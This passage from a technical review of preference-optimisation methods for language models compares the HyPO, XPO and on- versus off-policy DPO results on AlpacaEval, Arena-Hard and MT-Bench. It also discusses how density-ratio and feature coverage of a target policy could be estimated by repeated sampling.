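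The divergence from the starting model is weaker evidence about coverage of the target. With β = 0.05, the target could be this far from the starting model only if the reward range were at least 3.4. Some of the divergence may instead be the kind of error HyPO aims to prevent. The feature coverage coefficient could also be far smaller than either density ratio.

The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO's runs also included a penalty of 0.02 per token for longer responses, which DPO's did not. The comparison therefore tests HyPO's two penalties together. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0 to 28.4, and HyPO raised it to 30.7. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, HyPO scored 8.09, about the same as the starting model's 8.10, while DPO fell to 7.75. Training for one epoch on eight GPUs took 18 hours with HyPO and three hours with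 DPO.

### The preliminary test of XPO

Xie and colleagues tested their exploration bonus in the same year. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts and two responses per prompt in each round. The control was iterative DPO with the same setup and no bonus. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark in this table, is a set of difficult chat prompts:

| Round | DPO, AlpacaEval | XPO, AlpacaEval | DPO, Arena-Hard | XPO, Arena-Hard |
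|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO's win rates were about two points higher on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these rates by three or four points, so the difference could be noise. XPO also avoided a decline on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, where its final score was 75.97, compared with 72.93 for iterative DPO.

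The tested version of XPO draws both responses from the current policy, so from the second round its bonus lowers the probability of the model's own recent responses instead of the starting model's. The bonus was also very small, with a strength of 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Any advantage in the final round must therefore come from what XPO learned or the data it collected in earlier rounds.

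A much simpler form of exploration did about as well. An existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt scored 31.70 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but it required four times as many generated responses. Because the reported scores average over all prompts, they don't show whether XPO helped most on prompts where the starting model rarely writes a good answer, which is where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

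### When responses from other models work better

Sun et al., in their ICLR 2026 paper, compare on-policy and off-policy data using the same prompts and the same labeller. Each model trained for two rounds with β = 0.01. In each round, the comparisons came either from the current model or from UltraFeedback, whose responses several other language models had written. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The first-round changes in length-controlled win rate were:

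| Model | Win rate at the start | Change with off-policy data | Change with on-policy data | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 | 0.62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.41 | +1.83 | −0.56 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.81 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.22 |

In the first round, the current model is also the reference policy, so the table compares two fixed samplers, the starting model and a collection of other models. Llama-3 improved more when trained on its own responses, while the other four did better with responses from the collection.

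The gain from Zephyr's second round of training depended on the type of data used in the first. After a first round of off-policy training, on-policy data raised the win rate by 12.5 points to 33.28%, while more off-policy data added only 3.0 points. After a first round of on-policy training, off-policy data still helped more, but it raised the win rate by 8.5 points to only 22.22%, compared with a gain of 5.5 points from more on-policy data.

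Sun et al. propose that training has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model benefits most from diverse responses because it rarely produces good ones itself. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, its own responses are good enough to be the more useful data. Sun et al. predict which stage a model is in from its boundary score, the share of comparisons that its responses win against off-policy responses to the same prompts. They recommend on-policy data when the score is above 0.5.

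Zephyr's results fit the recursion in Kim and colleagues' theorem if the data from other models brought the model close enough to the target for its own samples to become useful. The fixed design in their two-round method has a similar purpose.

Other explanations are possible. UltraFeedback pairs the highest-scoring of four responses with a random one of the others, whereas each on-policy pair contains two unselected samples from the policy. The off-policy pairs may therefore differ more in quality and have clearer labels. The second off-policy round also appears to reuse the first round's comparisons, which would put it at a disadvantage to a second round that uses fresh on-policy data after an off-policy first round.

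Sun et al. generated on-policy responses at temperature 0.7, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If one token has a 99% chance and another 1%, this rule never selects the second. The data are therefore narrower than the on-policy data in the theory, which assumes draws from the full distribution. The training method also differs from the theory because it resets the reference policy every round, as REBEL does.

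To separate the effect of diversity from that of the data's source, Sun et al. trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but they added only 5.4 points in the first round, about the same as Zephyr's own responses. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points. With length adjusted for, a GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama-3 responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, so higher quality seems to have become more useful later in training.

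The evidence on diversity is weaker. The paper measures diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the model being trained. Two very different responses can have the same probability, and a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one with similar content. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how well the data cover the feature differences that matter for reward.

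For the weakest models, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, off-policy data did better than on-policy data in all six second-round comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A win rate of 5% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so few of these differences would be convincing alone.

The boundary score also gave some wrong predictions. It was 0.58 for Zephyr after an on-policy round, which favoured more on-policy data, but off-policy data worked better. With SLiC-HF, a different training loss, the score favoured on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but the win rate then fell from 28.88 to 12.66.

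The score measures quality relative to a dataset, which can differ sharply from coverage. A model that writes the best answer one time in ten and a poor answer otherwise could score about 0.1, even though its density-ratio coverage is at most 10 for that answer. Another model could beat the dataset every time, and so score 1, but have infinite density-ratio coverage because it never writes the much better answer that the target is likely to write.

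### Estimating coverage by repeated sampling

A more direct approach is to draw many responses to each prompt from the starting model and count how many are good. When a program can check the answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, this chance is $1-(1-p)^k$.

The success rate gives a lower bound on density-ratio coverage. Let q be the target's probability of producing a correct response. No correct response is more than $C_{\text{ratio}}$ times as likely under the target as under the starting model, so their total probability satisfies $q \le C_{\text{ratio}}\,p$, and therefore

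$$C_{\text{ratio}} \ge \frac{q}{p}.$$

Coverage equals this bound in the first section's two-response example, but it could be much larger if the target strongly prefers one unusual kind of correct response.

The estimate becomes exact when the reward is 1 for every correct response and 0 for every other. The closed-form solution then raises the probability of all correct responses by the same factor:

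$$C_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the reference policy answers correctly with probability p. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy is about 956 times as likely as the reference policy to answer correctly when p = 0.001, and about twice as likely when p = 0.5. Mathematics problems with a single checkable answer come close to this case if only the final answer matters.

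Human preferences are harder because responses differ by degrees. For one prompt, coverage is then

$$C_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]},$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest reward of any response that the starting model can produce. Repeated sampling may miss that response, and the average in the denominator can also depend almost entirely on rare draws. In the two-response example, 100 samples have a 90% chance of containing only the bad response. The estimated coverage would then be 1, apparently perfect, when the true value is about 900.

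Zero successes are also hard to interpret. After 1,000 failures, p is probably below 0.003, but it could be 0.001 or $10^{-12}$. If p is 0.001, an on-policy learner could learn to succeed with a few thousand comparisons, but if p is $10^{-12}$, it would have to generalise from other responses.

Averaging over prompts hides further differences. An average pass@100 of 63% could mean that every prompt has a 1% success rate, in which case the ratio q/p is at most 100 everywhere, or that the model always solves 63% of the prompts and never solves the rest. The theorems that use density ratios take the maximum over prompts, so in the second case the unsolved prompts determine the bound.

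Success rates measure the feature coverage in Kim and colleagues' theorem even less directly, because comparisons between a model's responses can still show which features people prefer when none of the responses is good. Measuring feature coverage would require samples from both the target and the starting model, and measuring C(R) would require finding the worst case over many other policies.

Researchers could use a fully trained model in place of the unknown target policy. They could sample responses from the starting model and the trained model, take features from a hidden layer, and calculate how much larger the trained model's feature variance is in each direction. This would estimate how well the starting model covers the policy that training found. If training never produced a better kind of response, the estimate would omit the features that distinguish it and would overstate coverage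 of the target policy.
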